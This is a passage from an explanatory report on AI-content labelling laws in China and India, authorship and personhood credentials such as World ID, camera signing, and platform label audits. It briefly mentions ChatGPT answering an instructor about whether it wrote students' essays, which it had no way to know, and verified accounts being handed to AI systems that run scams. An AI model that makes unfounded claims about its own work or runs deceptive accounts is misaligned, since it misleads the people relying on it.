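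Removing the label would put the cartoonist at further legal risk. The 2025 Measures prohibit "malicious" removal, which might not apply to someone protecting herself, but the 2022 rules prohibit removal by technical means whatever the motive. Neither contains an exception for satire. The 2022 rules also forbid using deep synthesis to damage the country's image, which could cover a joke about a minister.

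The police might not need the label, because the AI service may have reported her prompt and the social network can identify the account that posted the video. The label would help the police most if hundreds of people had reposted the video and nobody could tell who uploaded it first, because every intact copy would still carry the AI service's number.

### Evidence of enforcement

Chinese authorities have punished people for videos much like hers. In June 2026, they took action against accounts that had posted AI spoofs of the defence ministry's spokesperson and other military figures, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國處置一批利用AI製作生成涉軍虛假信息賬號* (2026). The regulator said such accounts misled the public and damaged the military's image, according to Jiang's *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (2026). The same crackdown also covered accounts that had used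 invented soldiers' stories to sell health products.

A November campaign against AI impersonation had a similar mixture of targets. The authorities dealt with 3,961 accounts, according to Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026). Many used fake celebrities to sell goods, and some spread a false claim that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. One showed well-known people in vulgar dances and intimate scenes. Most of this is ordinary fraud or abuse, but the authorities can also use the same powers against mockery.

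Regulators have also enforced the labelling duty itself. In February 2026 they had platforms remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items over missing labels. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) describes this as the first major action disclosed under the rules. In April they punished three platforms, and the individuals responsible, for labelling failures. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports a larger figure, 5.61 million items removed by September, but that campaign also covered violent content, impersonation and harm to children.

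None of these figures shows that a hidden label led the police to anyone. In August the police published 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man surnamed Xue who posted a fake car crash on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. One man's offence included claiming that a company's genuine video was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. The police clearly identified these people, but Xinhua does not report how.

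The most direct evidence of tracing is a claim by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, reported by Xinhua, that the time needed to trace responsibility in one cross-border investigation into AI-generated fake news fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. This is one case, reported by a state news agency in an article praising the rules, so it is weak evidence of how well tracing usually works. The article is better evidence of what officials want from the labels, since it describes the hidden metadata as being "for tracing responsibility". Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* also cites an engineer at China's national computer emergency centre who praised the Measures for helping to make AI traceable.

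### India's permanent identifiers and three-hour deadline

India also wants synthetic media to be traceable, but its 2026 rules focus on platforms and how quickly they act. The electronics and IT ministry announced the amendments on 10 February, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, and they took effect ten days later. They cover audio, pictures and video made or altered with AI or another algorithm to seem real. The legal news site Bar and Bench reports that routine editing, translation and accessibility improvements are exempt, provided the result is not false or misleading.

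Services that let people create or share synthetic media must ensure that it is prominently labelled. The ministry had proposed that labels cover 10% of the picture but dropped that requirement. Where technically feasible, a file must also contain permanent metadata or another provenance record with a unique identifier, to show which "computer resource" was used to make or modify it.

That phrase could refer to an AI company's server or to a person's own laptop. An identifier for one laptop would work like the serial number in a printer's yellow dots, while an identifier for a server shared by millions of customers reveals little without the company's logs.

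Large social networks must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic content, according to the legal publisher Chambers. These duties do not include verifying the uploader's real name. Services also must not let people remove the labels or the permanent metadata, so a cartoonist who wanted to protect herself could not rely on an app to remove them.

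Platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid government or court order, down from 36. For complaints about nudity or impersonation, the deadline has fallen from 24 hours to two. A platform that fails to comply may lose its protection from liability for what users post.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The Indian government argues that labels help people recognise synthetic media and prevent deception. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament in August that traceable metadata was part of the response to deepfakes (IANS, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). Officials say the 36-hour takedown deadline was too long once content had gone viral (Singh, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, 2026). The government has also introduced its own detection tools and a portal called SAHYOG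 that centralises removal notices (IANS, *India Cracks Down on Deepfakes*, 2026).

Critics have concentrated on censorship. *The 3-Hour Countdown* (Bordoloi, 2026) described a "free speech firestorm" on the day the rules took effect. Singh reports free-speech advocates' concerns about what platforms will remove, and warns that short deadlines leave little time for human review, so automated systems may delete parody, satire and political commentary. A platform that receives an order has three hours to decide, for example, whether a video of a minister is a deepfake or a joke. It risks very little by deleting the video, but could lose its legal protection by keeping it. The government must now give reasons in its notices, but the platform may still remove the video before the person who made it knows about the order.

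Fast removal is easiest to justify for intimate images, because every hour adds to the harm, and the two-hour rule already covers complaints about those. It is much harder to justify for political videos, which the three-hour rule covers if the government says they are unlawful. The courts may still change the system. In September the Supreme Court paused a Gujarat High Court case about deepfakes while the government sought to have it transferred to the Supreme Court (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*).

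The identifier matters more to the cartoonist's privacy than the removal of her video. Deleting the video from one network does not reveal her name, and copies elsewhere still contain the identifier.

### The same number with different records behind it

China's rules come close to disproving the hypothesis that output marking mainly burdens AI companies. They require a content number, verified users and logs. They do not explicitly require the provider to connect these, but they do require a record of the recipient for files without a visible label.

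Whether police can trace a marked file to a user depends on the provider's records rather than the mark itself. Suppose two providers put identical numbers in their files. One deletes the link between number and account after a day, while the other keeps it for six months and has checked every customer's identity document. If the police ask on the third day, only the second provider can give them a name. A government could turn the first system into the second by changing the rules on accounts and logs, without changing the labels.

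If a government required Google to log its certificate requests and register every Pixel's owner, a photo signed by a Pixel phone could also be as easy to trace as a Chinese AI video.

It still matters which kind of content carries the mark, because some kinds are easier to avoid making than others. The cartoonist can draw the sleeping minister by hand if she fears the AI company's log, but someone who sees the police beating a protester needs a camera to record it.

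## Proving that a person wrote a text or holds an account

A chip in a camera can sign what the sensor recorded, but writing has no equivalent. A keyboard registers which keys somebody pressed, not whether the sentence came from the writer's head or from another screen. The marcher typing her own account of the police charge and a student copying out a chatbot's essay from his phone both produce a series of keystrokes. A signature on either file would show only that nobody had changed the text since it was signed.

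People who want to show that a person wrote a text therefore have to offer other evidence. An author can state that she wrote it and accept a penalty if that is false, or let software record her while she writes. She can also prove that a human holds the account that posted the text, but this doesn't show who wrote it.

### The author's word

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, authors sign an agreement that the text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI writing. They may use a spelling and grammar checker that changes single words, but not a tool that rewrites whole sentences. Literary Hub reported in March 2026 that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles.

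The Guild checks authors rather than their books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. Members prove who they are when they join, while non-members pay $10 a title and verify their identity through a company called Veriff. Each title gets a registration number that readers can look up in a public database. An author who lies breaches the licence and infringes a trademark, and may have to pay significant damages.

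So a dissident who publishes a memoir under a pen name must first identify herself to the Guild or to Veriff. This creates a record that could connect her to the book but doesn't show that she wrote it.

The Guild rejects the complaint that this is merely an honour system, noting that publishers also rely on an author's signed promise that a book is original. The comparison fits an author with a reputation to lose better than someone who turns out AI novels under disposable titles, although the Guild limits how many new titles an author can register in a year.

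Other labels require less evidence, or much more. *Really, you made this without AI?*, Daily AI News' repost of a Verge article by Jess Weatherbed, counts at least 12 of them. Anyone can download the "Made by Human" badge. "Not by AI" requires that people do at least 90% of the work, but does not verify this. Most of the services Weatherbed checked have a human auditor review sketches or drafts, which is slow and gives a stranger access to unpublished work.

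### A recording of the writing

Software can collect the drafts automatically. Grammarly Authorship, which many universities offer their students, tracks a document as someone writes it and produces a report on where the text came from. Tarleton State University's *Grammarly for Education* describes what happens to the data:

| Stage | What the data include | Where they are | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
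| Writing | Text typed and deleted, text pasted from websites, prompts to ChatGPT or Grammarly | Encrypted on the student's device | The student |
| Opening the report | The document's data | Grammarly's servers, for up to 24 hours | The student, while Grammarly processes the data |
| Sharing the report | The full text coloured by source, time spent, number of writing sessions, and an optional replay | Grammarly's servers, for 12 months | Anyone with the link |

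To tell a passage of Wikipedia from a passage of ChatGPT, the software also needs access to the clipboard.

Students can stop the tracking, preview the report and leave out the replay. Grammarly says they can also withdraw a shared report at any time. But the teacher who wants the report may decide what it includes and who can see it. In July 2026, St. John's University (2026) instructed students to make the report visible to anyone with the link and to tick the box that includes the replay.

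A replay of the writing process shows text that the writer deleted. If a reporter typed a source's name and then replaced it with "an official" before publication, the replay would expose the source. If a student deleted a paragraph about her own illness before handing in an essay, her teacher could still see it in the replay.

Other recorders collect data about the typing itself. According to its *Privacy & Security*, WriteTrack records how long the writer holds down each key, the intervals between keystrokes, and when she switches to another window. It processes these data on her device, unless the developer who installed it sends them elsewhere. Typing rhythm can help identify a person, so someone who obtained recordings of two anonymous texts might be able to tell that the same person wrote both. WriteTrack also reports dictation as a separate source of text, which could reveal a writer's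 disability.

For all this, a recording cannot show who thought of the words. Grammarly separates typed text from pasted text, so an essay that a student reads off his phone and types in by hand would count as human-typed. At 40 words a minute, retyping 1,500 words takes

1,500 ÷ 40 = 37.5 minutes

If a student typed up an essay she had drafted in a notebook, the replay would show the text appearing fairly steadily from beginning to end, which might make a teacher suspicious. Her honest work could even look worse than copied work if she drafted it in a desktop program that Grammarly cannot read and pasted it in, because the report would label it "copied from an unknown source".

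### False accusations

Writers put up with such recording partly because other people's suspicions are hard to answer. Weatherbed dreads hearing that her work "looks like AI". Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* predicts that proving humanness will become a legal burden on creators, who may need to document how they worked or even leave in imperfections on purpose.

Students had good reason to worry about early AI detectors, because the detectors' mistakes could fall mainly on one group. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors classed more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors looked for predictable wording,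 and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. The sample was small and the products have changed since, so the figure does not give today's error rate.

Also in 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays and withheld grades because of its answers, although the chatbot had no way to determine this. At least one student cleared himself with time-stamps from Google Docs, which saves a document's history. An equally honest classmate who had written offline might have had no such evidence.

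A recording can therefore clear an innocent student, though it would not catch a patient cheat. But as recording becomes common, teachers may start to treat a missing report as a sign of guilt, much as viewers may come to distrust photos without credentials.

### Credentials that show only that someone is human

Proving that an account belongs to a human requires no information about how the text was produced. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe how a person could do this without giving a name. They feared that AI would let one person run thousands of convincing accounts, and that websites would respond by demanding everyone's identity documents. A personhood credential would let a website limit each person to a few accounts without learning who anyone is.

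A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a tax authority that gives one credential to each holder of a tax number, or a private body that scans faces or eyes. The issuer needs evidence that traces back to a physical encounter, such as a passport. This requirement rests on an assumption Adler and colleagues made in 2024, that AI could neither appear in person nor forge advanced cryptography. The issuer also checks that it has not already given the person a credential, and keeps as little information about her as possible. Credentials expire or require a fresh check, which limits the use of stolen or sold ones.

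In one common design, the holder's phone keeps a random secret. When she joins a website, the phone computes

pseudonym = hash(secret, name of the website)

and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the secret belongs to one of the enrolled credentials. If she tries to open a second account on the same forum, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse. The forum can also keep her out after banning her. On a dating site, the phone produces a different pseudonym, and nobody can tell from the two hashes that they share a secret.

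Adler and colleagues require that this hold even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. That is stricter than the protection on a Pixel 10, where Google could recognise the certificates it issued if it kept a log. The credential does not stop websites from tracking visitors by their browser or IP address.

A single issuer would have great power, since it could shut someone out of much of the internet. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person. Suppose a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential. A person could open at most five accounts, and someone who wanted 10,000 fake supporters would need credentials from at least

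10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 people

Buying or borrowing those is possible, but it costs far more than running a program.

### World and its Orbs

World, formerly Worldcoin, is trying to give everyone a credential of this kind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and eyes.

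According to Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the Orb then checks that a living human is in front of it and turns the eye images into a string of data called an iris code. It sends the images and the code to the person's phone in encrypted form, then deletes its own copies. World still has to check whether the same person has enrolled before, but it can't do this by comparing ordinary hashes, because two scans of one eye differ slightly and would produce different hashes.

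World's answer is to split the code into random pieces. Suppose one digit of a code is 7. The Orb could pick two random digits, 4 and 9, and choose a third so that the sum ends in 7:

4 + 9 + 4 = 17

Three organisations each receive one digit. Any two of them together learn nothing about the original, because the missing digit could be anything. The organisations can compute whether two codes match without reassembling either. World's real system is more complex but relies on the same idea. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that independent organisations run it, and that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation takes part.

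To use the credential, the phone proves that it holds the secret behind one entry in a public list of verified users, without revealing which entry. It produces a different hash for each action, as in Adler and colleagues' scheme.

The protection against linking is strong, but users must still trust the organisations that hold the pieces not to combine them. World's app also collects more than the Orb does, including the IP address, the device number and a list of installed apps. Tools for Humanity keeps such data for up to two years and may share it with the police. Installing the app could therefore expose a dissident even if the credential on her phone is unlinkable.

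*Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, an early assessment from Cryptography Engineering, found few direct dangers in using iris codes only to spot duplicates, but much greater ones if a scan could authorise payments. Tools for Humanity has since started selling World ID to banks and employers. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes a check for Zoom calls that the company released in October 2026. It compares the Orb's photo of a user's face with a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge.

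The company offers to place Orbs in clients' offices. An employee who would never have looked for an Orb might find it hard to refuse one her manager installed. Photographers face the same kind of pressure when an editor accepts only signed pictures.

World has far fewer users than its founders hoped. Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, said in July that more than 39 million people had joined and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million. The original goal was a billion, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which cites Business Insider. The number of verified users also affects privacy, because a proof hides its holder among them. Worldwide, that group is more than 18 million people, but if a website can tell that the holder is in a country with only 500 verified users, her anonymity set is 500.

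### What the regulators decided

Several authorities objected to World obtaining consent by giving people cryptocurrency for a scan. Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had induced people to consent, and ordered it to delete their biometric data. Kenya's data protection commissioner later confirmed the deletion, according to the OECD's *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data Collected from Kenyans* (2026). In October 2025 the Philippine regulator told the company to stop all data processing, finding that the payments amounted to "undue influence". The company replied that it had complied with all applicable Philippine laws, according to CoinGeek. A month later, Thailand ordered World to delete 1.2 million iris scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025).

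A person who needs money may agree to a scan she would otherwise refuse, and better cryptographic protection of the result does not change that. Tools for Humanity seems to have partly accepted this objection, since it planned to offer people in Spain services and subscriptions instead of tokens.

Other decisions concern how World collects and handles data. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". The Bavarian authority that supervises World in the EU ordered it to provide a proper deletion procedure and to obtain explicit consent for certain steps (announced in BayLDA, 2024). In the decision itself (BayLDA, 2025), the authority also reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024.

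World says it deleted those codes when it introduced a split-data system in May 2024, according to DL News' *Sam Altman's World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. The company appealed against the decision, and Euronews (2024) reports that it wants the authorities to settle whether its methods count as anonymisation under EU law. Damien Kieran, who was World's chief privacy officer at the time and has since left, suggested that the Bavarian regulator privately thought the technology "rather good" but was under pressure.

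If the split codes legally count as anonymous, European data protection law no longer covers them and users cannot demand their deletion. But a system that let a person erase every trace would also let her enrol again, which would defeat the limit of one credential per person.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, suspended World's scanning in March 2024, and a court upheld the suspension, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision* (2024). When Tools for Humanity announced a return with its newer safeguards, AEPD (2026) issued a preventive warning in February that the company's plans might break the law, without making a finding. The company postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

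Besides the storage of iris codes, the agency questioned who controls the data. Tools for Humanity says that users alone hold their data, on their own phones, but they appear to reach it only through the company's app, so the company may keep some control. The agency also wants the company to consider whether a less intrusive method without biometrics would work as well. Adler and colleagues had already described such a method, in which a passport or tax number could support a credential. For someone who fears her own government, however, an eye scan by a foreign company might be safer than a credential from the tax office.

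Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, responds to the general distrust by pointing to the project's open-source code and saying that people don't have to give their photos to Altman or anyone at World. As with Apple's servers, experts can use the published code to check the system's design, but not the conduct of the organisations that run it.

### A real person with somebody else's words

Suppose the person who invented the police beating has a World ID. He asks a chatbot for a moving eyewitness story to go with the picture, and posts both from an account that a website marks as human. The mark is correct, because he is a real person and this is his only account on the site. But he did not write the story, and the beating did not happen. A text watermark showing that AI produced the words would not contradict the credential.

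Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a verified person can post misleading AI content or hand a dating profile to an AI system that runs a scam. They expect the benefit to come from limiting scale, since a liar with only one account can't use fake supporters to spread the story. If a website doesn't limit the number of accounts per credential, they also expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the accounts to AI systems.

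Even the Zoom badge, which involves checking a live face, covers only part of a conversation. One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. During the check, the person on screen could be reading out sentences a model had just written.

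## Who has reason to sign, mark or check

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials to its photos, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Camera makers now charge for signing. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* costs photographers $24.99 a year for a licence that lets a supported camera sign still photos, though not video. They can then upload a picture to Sony and get a report on its capture and editing, with a link to send to clients or post online. A free plan includes one report credit a month, and $7.99 a month buys 30. With the licence, a year on the $7.99 plan costs

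$24.99 + 12 × $7.99 = $120.87

The camera also records evidence that it faced a three-dimensional subject, which should reveal when someone has photographed a screen. The photographer chooses most of what the report shows and does not have to reveal the original image. So the marcher could blur her friend's face and still share proof that a camera took the picture. Apple's feature does not allow this. But Sony would receive her upload, and her payment could connect her name to it.

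A professional might gladly pay $121 a year to reassure clients who suspect them of using AI. But photographers have also had reason to remove provenance records. In 2024, Instagram was putting a "Made with AI" label on real photos with minor AI edits. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) found that pasting the edited picture into a new Photoshop document was enough to avoid the label.

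The marcher is unlikely to buy a licence for one afternoon's photos. She will probably sign them only if her phone does it automatically, and phones that do this are becoming more common. In May 2026, Google announced that it was extending Content Credentials to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

### Newsrooms that want readers to notice a missing signature

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, has begun signing its own photos on its website as a beta feature, and plans to add audio and video. Readers can open a "cr" mark beside a picture to see who published it and what changes they made. A grant from BBC Media Action paid for two professional cameras and some software subscriptions, and the certificate company SSL.com supplied the certificates for free. A newsroom without such support would have to pay for these itself.

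*ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026), a report on an October summit in Tokyo, covers the broadcaster's decision. Kodera writes that AI output now looks so real that the task has shifted from exposing fakes with C2PA, as people once hoped to do, to signing what is genuine. Broadcasters need equipment that preserves the signature from the lens to the viewer's screen. Adobe Premiere supports this, but the specialised programs many stations use to edit news do not.

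Newsrooms have a reason to sign that the marcher lacks, which is to guard against impersonation. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* reports that Khalifa Said Rashid of the Tanzanian outlet Chanzo complained at a 2025 session about people impersonating its brand. If an outlet signs everything it publishes, readers can be suspicious of an unsigned video with its logo. The outlet's certificate also names an organisation that is already public, so signing need not expose the person who held the camera.

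### AI companies and the cost of a label

AI companies now mark content partly to obey the law, but marking can also bring in business. Google has launched a detection service that companies can use to label media or catch insurance fraud. By May 2026, Google's SynthID watermark was in 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, and the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs were adopting it for their products.

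The main commercial drawback of a label is that it can make content less appealing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text with an AI label. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Earlier experiments had mixed results, perhaps partly because their volunteers did not represent the population.

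A company that marks its output may lose customers to rivals that don't, as OpenAI feared when it held back its text watermark. A law that covers every provider reduces that risk, but it also gives people who want to deceive a stronger reason to run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Viewers have so far made little use of the marks. Google reported 50 million checks in its Gemini app by May 2026, which is one for every

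100,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 2,000

images and videos it had marked. The checks began much later than the marking, and many of the marked files may never have left their makers' phones. Even so, few people stop to investigate a picture as they scroll, so most will learn about a mark only if the platform shows it to them.

### What platforms do with the marks

Platforms have often failed to show Content Credentials. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms with its Content Credential attached. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

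Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new files, most of the platforms had improved:

| Platform | AI posts labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
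| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images, or 14% |

Some of the failures came from software that reads one company's records but not another's. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA, but Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's version, according to IPTC's account of the audit. Instagram recognised a standard metadata field in some of Meta's AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed it.

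Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at spotting AI content as it becomes more realistic, according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. He concludes that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media," meaning that camera makers would sign pictures when they are taken. Meta also plans to label camera-captured media on Instagram, starting with photos and videos from Pixel phones.

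Mosseri is probably right that detectors will struggle with unmarked fakes, as Hashmi and colleagues' tests of 20 detectors suggest. But that doesn't explain Instagram's result in the audit, because Indicator made its test files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and labelling known AI content from such companies should be relatively easy. The proposal would also move much of the work from Meta to camera makers and photographers, including photographers with good reasons not to sign.

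Platforms also ask users to declare their own use of AI. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* objects that such a label relies on the person with the most incentive to lie. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) makes the point using signalling theory, the study of how people convey information that others cannot easily check. A self-declared label is a "conventional" signal, which is reliable only if other people punish liars. A camera signature is closer to a "handicap" signal, which takes enough effort or resources to make lying unattractive, because forging a signature takes skill. However, honest photographers also have to spend money, obtain equipment and sometimes give up privacy to use one.

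Fear of losing users' attention is a weak excuse for leaving AI content unlabelled. An experiment cited in *Unspectacular Feed* found that labels did not significantly change how much people said they would engage with a post.

### One hundred pictures

Suppose a social network shows 100 pictures of the march, of which 80 are real and 20 are fabricated. With no signatures or marks at all, a picture chosen at random has an 80% chance of being real. Now suppose that 5% of the real pictures, or four of them, carry signatures. That leaves 76 real pictures and 20 fabricated ones unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned picture is real is

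76 ÷ (76 + 20) ≈ 79%

The marcher loses almost nothing by leaving her photo unsigned. But if 80% of the real pictures carry signatures, only 16 real ones remain in the unsigned group:

16 ÷ (16 + 20) ≈ 44%

Her photo is the same, but a careful viewer should now think it more likely to be fake than real. Because other people sign theirs, she loses more credibility by staying anonymous.

Marking by AI companies has the opposite effect. If nobody signs, and the companies mark 16 of the 20 fabrications, the chance that an unmarked picture is real becomes

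80 ÷ (80 + 4) ≈ 95%

She gains credibility without disclosing anything. The general formula, where *s* is the share of real pictures that carry signatures and *m* is the share of fabrications that carry marks, is

chance that a picture with neither is real = 80(1 − *s*) ÷ [80(1 − *s*) + 20(1 − *m*)]

| Real pictures signed | Fabrications marked | Real pictures with no signal | Fabrications with no signal | Chance that a picture with no signal is real |
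|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 5% | None | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| 80% | None | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| None | 80% | 80 | 4 | 95% |
| None | 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 10% | 16 | 18 | 47% |

If *s* and *m* are equal, the two effects cancel out, and an unsigned picture is as believable as it was before either scheme existed. The marcher is worse off whenever signing spreads among honest photographers faster than marking spreads among fabrications.

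That seems likely, because people who set out to deceive can choose tools that add no marks. Google has marked 100 billion items, but these include many harmless pictures, and the total does not show what share of deceptive pictures carry a mark. If only 10% do, marking raises the chance that an unmarked picture is real from 80% to just 82%. A platform that fails to label marked pictures has much the same effect. Even if every deceptive picture came from a company that marks its output, a network that labelled only 14% of them, as Instagram did in the audit, would leave about 17 of the 20 unlabelled, and the chance that an unlabelled picture is real would again be about 82%.

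The results also depend on how many pictures are fabricated. If half of the 100 were fabricated and 80% of the real ones were signed, an unsigned picture would have a 17% chance of being real. All these figures assume that nobody signs a fake, although Buchanan showed with a Pixel that fakes can be signed.

### When silence becomes bad news

Around 1980, economists worked out why a seller might reveal information that no law requires. Suppose buyers cannot see a product's quality, but sellers can prove it cheaply. Buyers assume that every seller who offers no proof has average quality, so the best of those sellers gain by proving that they are better. The average among the rest then falls, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to offer proof too. This continues until only the worst sellers offer no proof, and buyers learn to assume that any seller without proof has the lowest quality.

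The same process could draw in photographers. Suppose viewers fully believe signed photos, and a photographer would accept the privacy risk of signing only if it raised her credibility by at least 30 percentage points. When 5% of the real pictures carry signatures, signing would raise it from 79% to 100%, so she declines. Once 34 of the 80 do, an unsigned picture has about a 70% chance of being real:

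46 ÷ (46 + 20) ≈ 70%

Signing is now worth just over 30 points, so she signs, and the next person then loses slightly more by not signing.

The argument holds only if giving proof does people little harm, but a dissident who signs a picture could be imprisoned. Some honest people will therefore never sign, and viewers who assume the worst about every unsigned picture will misjudge them.

Real audiences also draw weaker conclusions than the theory predicts. In Jin, Luca and Martin's (2021) *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people played a game in which senders could reveal information to receivers or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. Social media users seldom find out whether a picture that fooled them was fake, so they may be slow to distrust unsigned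 pictures. For now, this gives some protection to the marcher, but also to forgers.

An organization with a good reputation can withhold information about its quality without harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely. Another study found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them. Similarly, a famous newspaper could leave its photos unsigned and rely on its reputation. An unknown witness has no reputation to rely on, yet she may have the strongest reason to keep her identity secret.

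### How people judge pictures without labels

Experiments on AI labels give some idea of how closely viewers follow this arithmetic. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had images made by people. In each half, six posts made true claims and six made false ones. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and for a third the researchers labelled eight of the 24 posts wrongly.

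| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made image | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant difference |

Labels helped participants slightly in rejecting false claims with AI images. They correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time without one. They seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true, even when some of the labels were wrong.

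These results weaken the hope that honest photographers like the marcher will become more credible if AI companies mark their output. Belief in true claims with human-made images did not measurably rise. Marking instead helped people who use real photographs to support false claims, such as someone who posts last year's photograph of a police line with a new caption. An experiment on headlines, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found no such spillover, so the effect may be limited to images.

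Readers' trust in a post also depends on the posts around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which people read the same human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when readers thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human work. In research on warnings about disputed content, unlabelled items gained credibility when others carried warnings, even after researchers had explained how the labelling worked. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

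Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest certifying authentic content as well as labelling AI content. Google takes a similar approach on the Pixel, where it separates files that carry proof of how they were made from files that don't. This avoids implying that every unlabelled picture is real, but it puts a photo from the marcher's old phone in the same category as an unmarked fake. These experiments varied AI labels and warnings, not camera signatures, so the fall to 44% shows what a careful viewer should infer but doesn't measure what ordinary viewers would think.

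### Making it safer to sign and safer not to

Activists and journalists who sign are harder to pick out if millions of people sign ordinary photos too. But widespread signing also causes the fall from 79% to 44%, so it helps people who sign but harms those who don't. Widespread signing is a good remedy only if nearly everyone can sign safely.

That makes the default settings important. The marcher can sign with much less risk if new phones hide her identity from viewers and certificate issuers, and leave out names and locations unless she adds them. One-use certificates like the Pixel's already provide part of this protection. If phones that sign become common before their signatures are anonymous, she will face pressure to sign while it is still dangerous. Regulators and standards bodies could avoid this by requiring unlinkable signatures before they encourage everyone to sign.

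People with older phones would still be unable to sign, and a photographer can lose her label by making some edits that protect privacy. YouTube shows "Captured with a camera" only on videos with no edits to the sound or picture, so an activist loses the label if she blurs faces or disguises a voice to protect someone. C2PA can record both that a camera captured the video and that someone later blurred part of it, so YouTube could show both facts instead.

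YouTube correctly tells viewers that a missing label does not mean anyone has altered the video, but research on the implied truth effect suggests that an explanation alone may not change how people interpret the labels. YouTube's explanation also doesn't cover how widely it recommends unsigned videos.

A platform could promise not to demote a picture just because it lacks a signature, but still act on evidence that it is fake. Outsiders could test this promise much as Indicator tested the labels, by posting signed and unsigned copies of similar photos from comparable accounts and counting how many people see each. The promise would fit Castellanos and Santos's view that efforts to protect the public from deception should not demand more proof from the people who would find it hardest to provide.

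It would not stop viewers from drawing their own conclusions. If they would doubt a witness's unsigned photo, her best option may be to have a newsroom check it and publish it under the newsroom's own signature.

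## What each approach offers to the oversight of advanced AI

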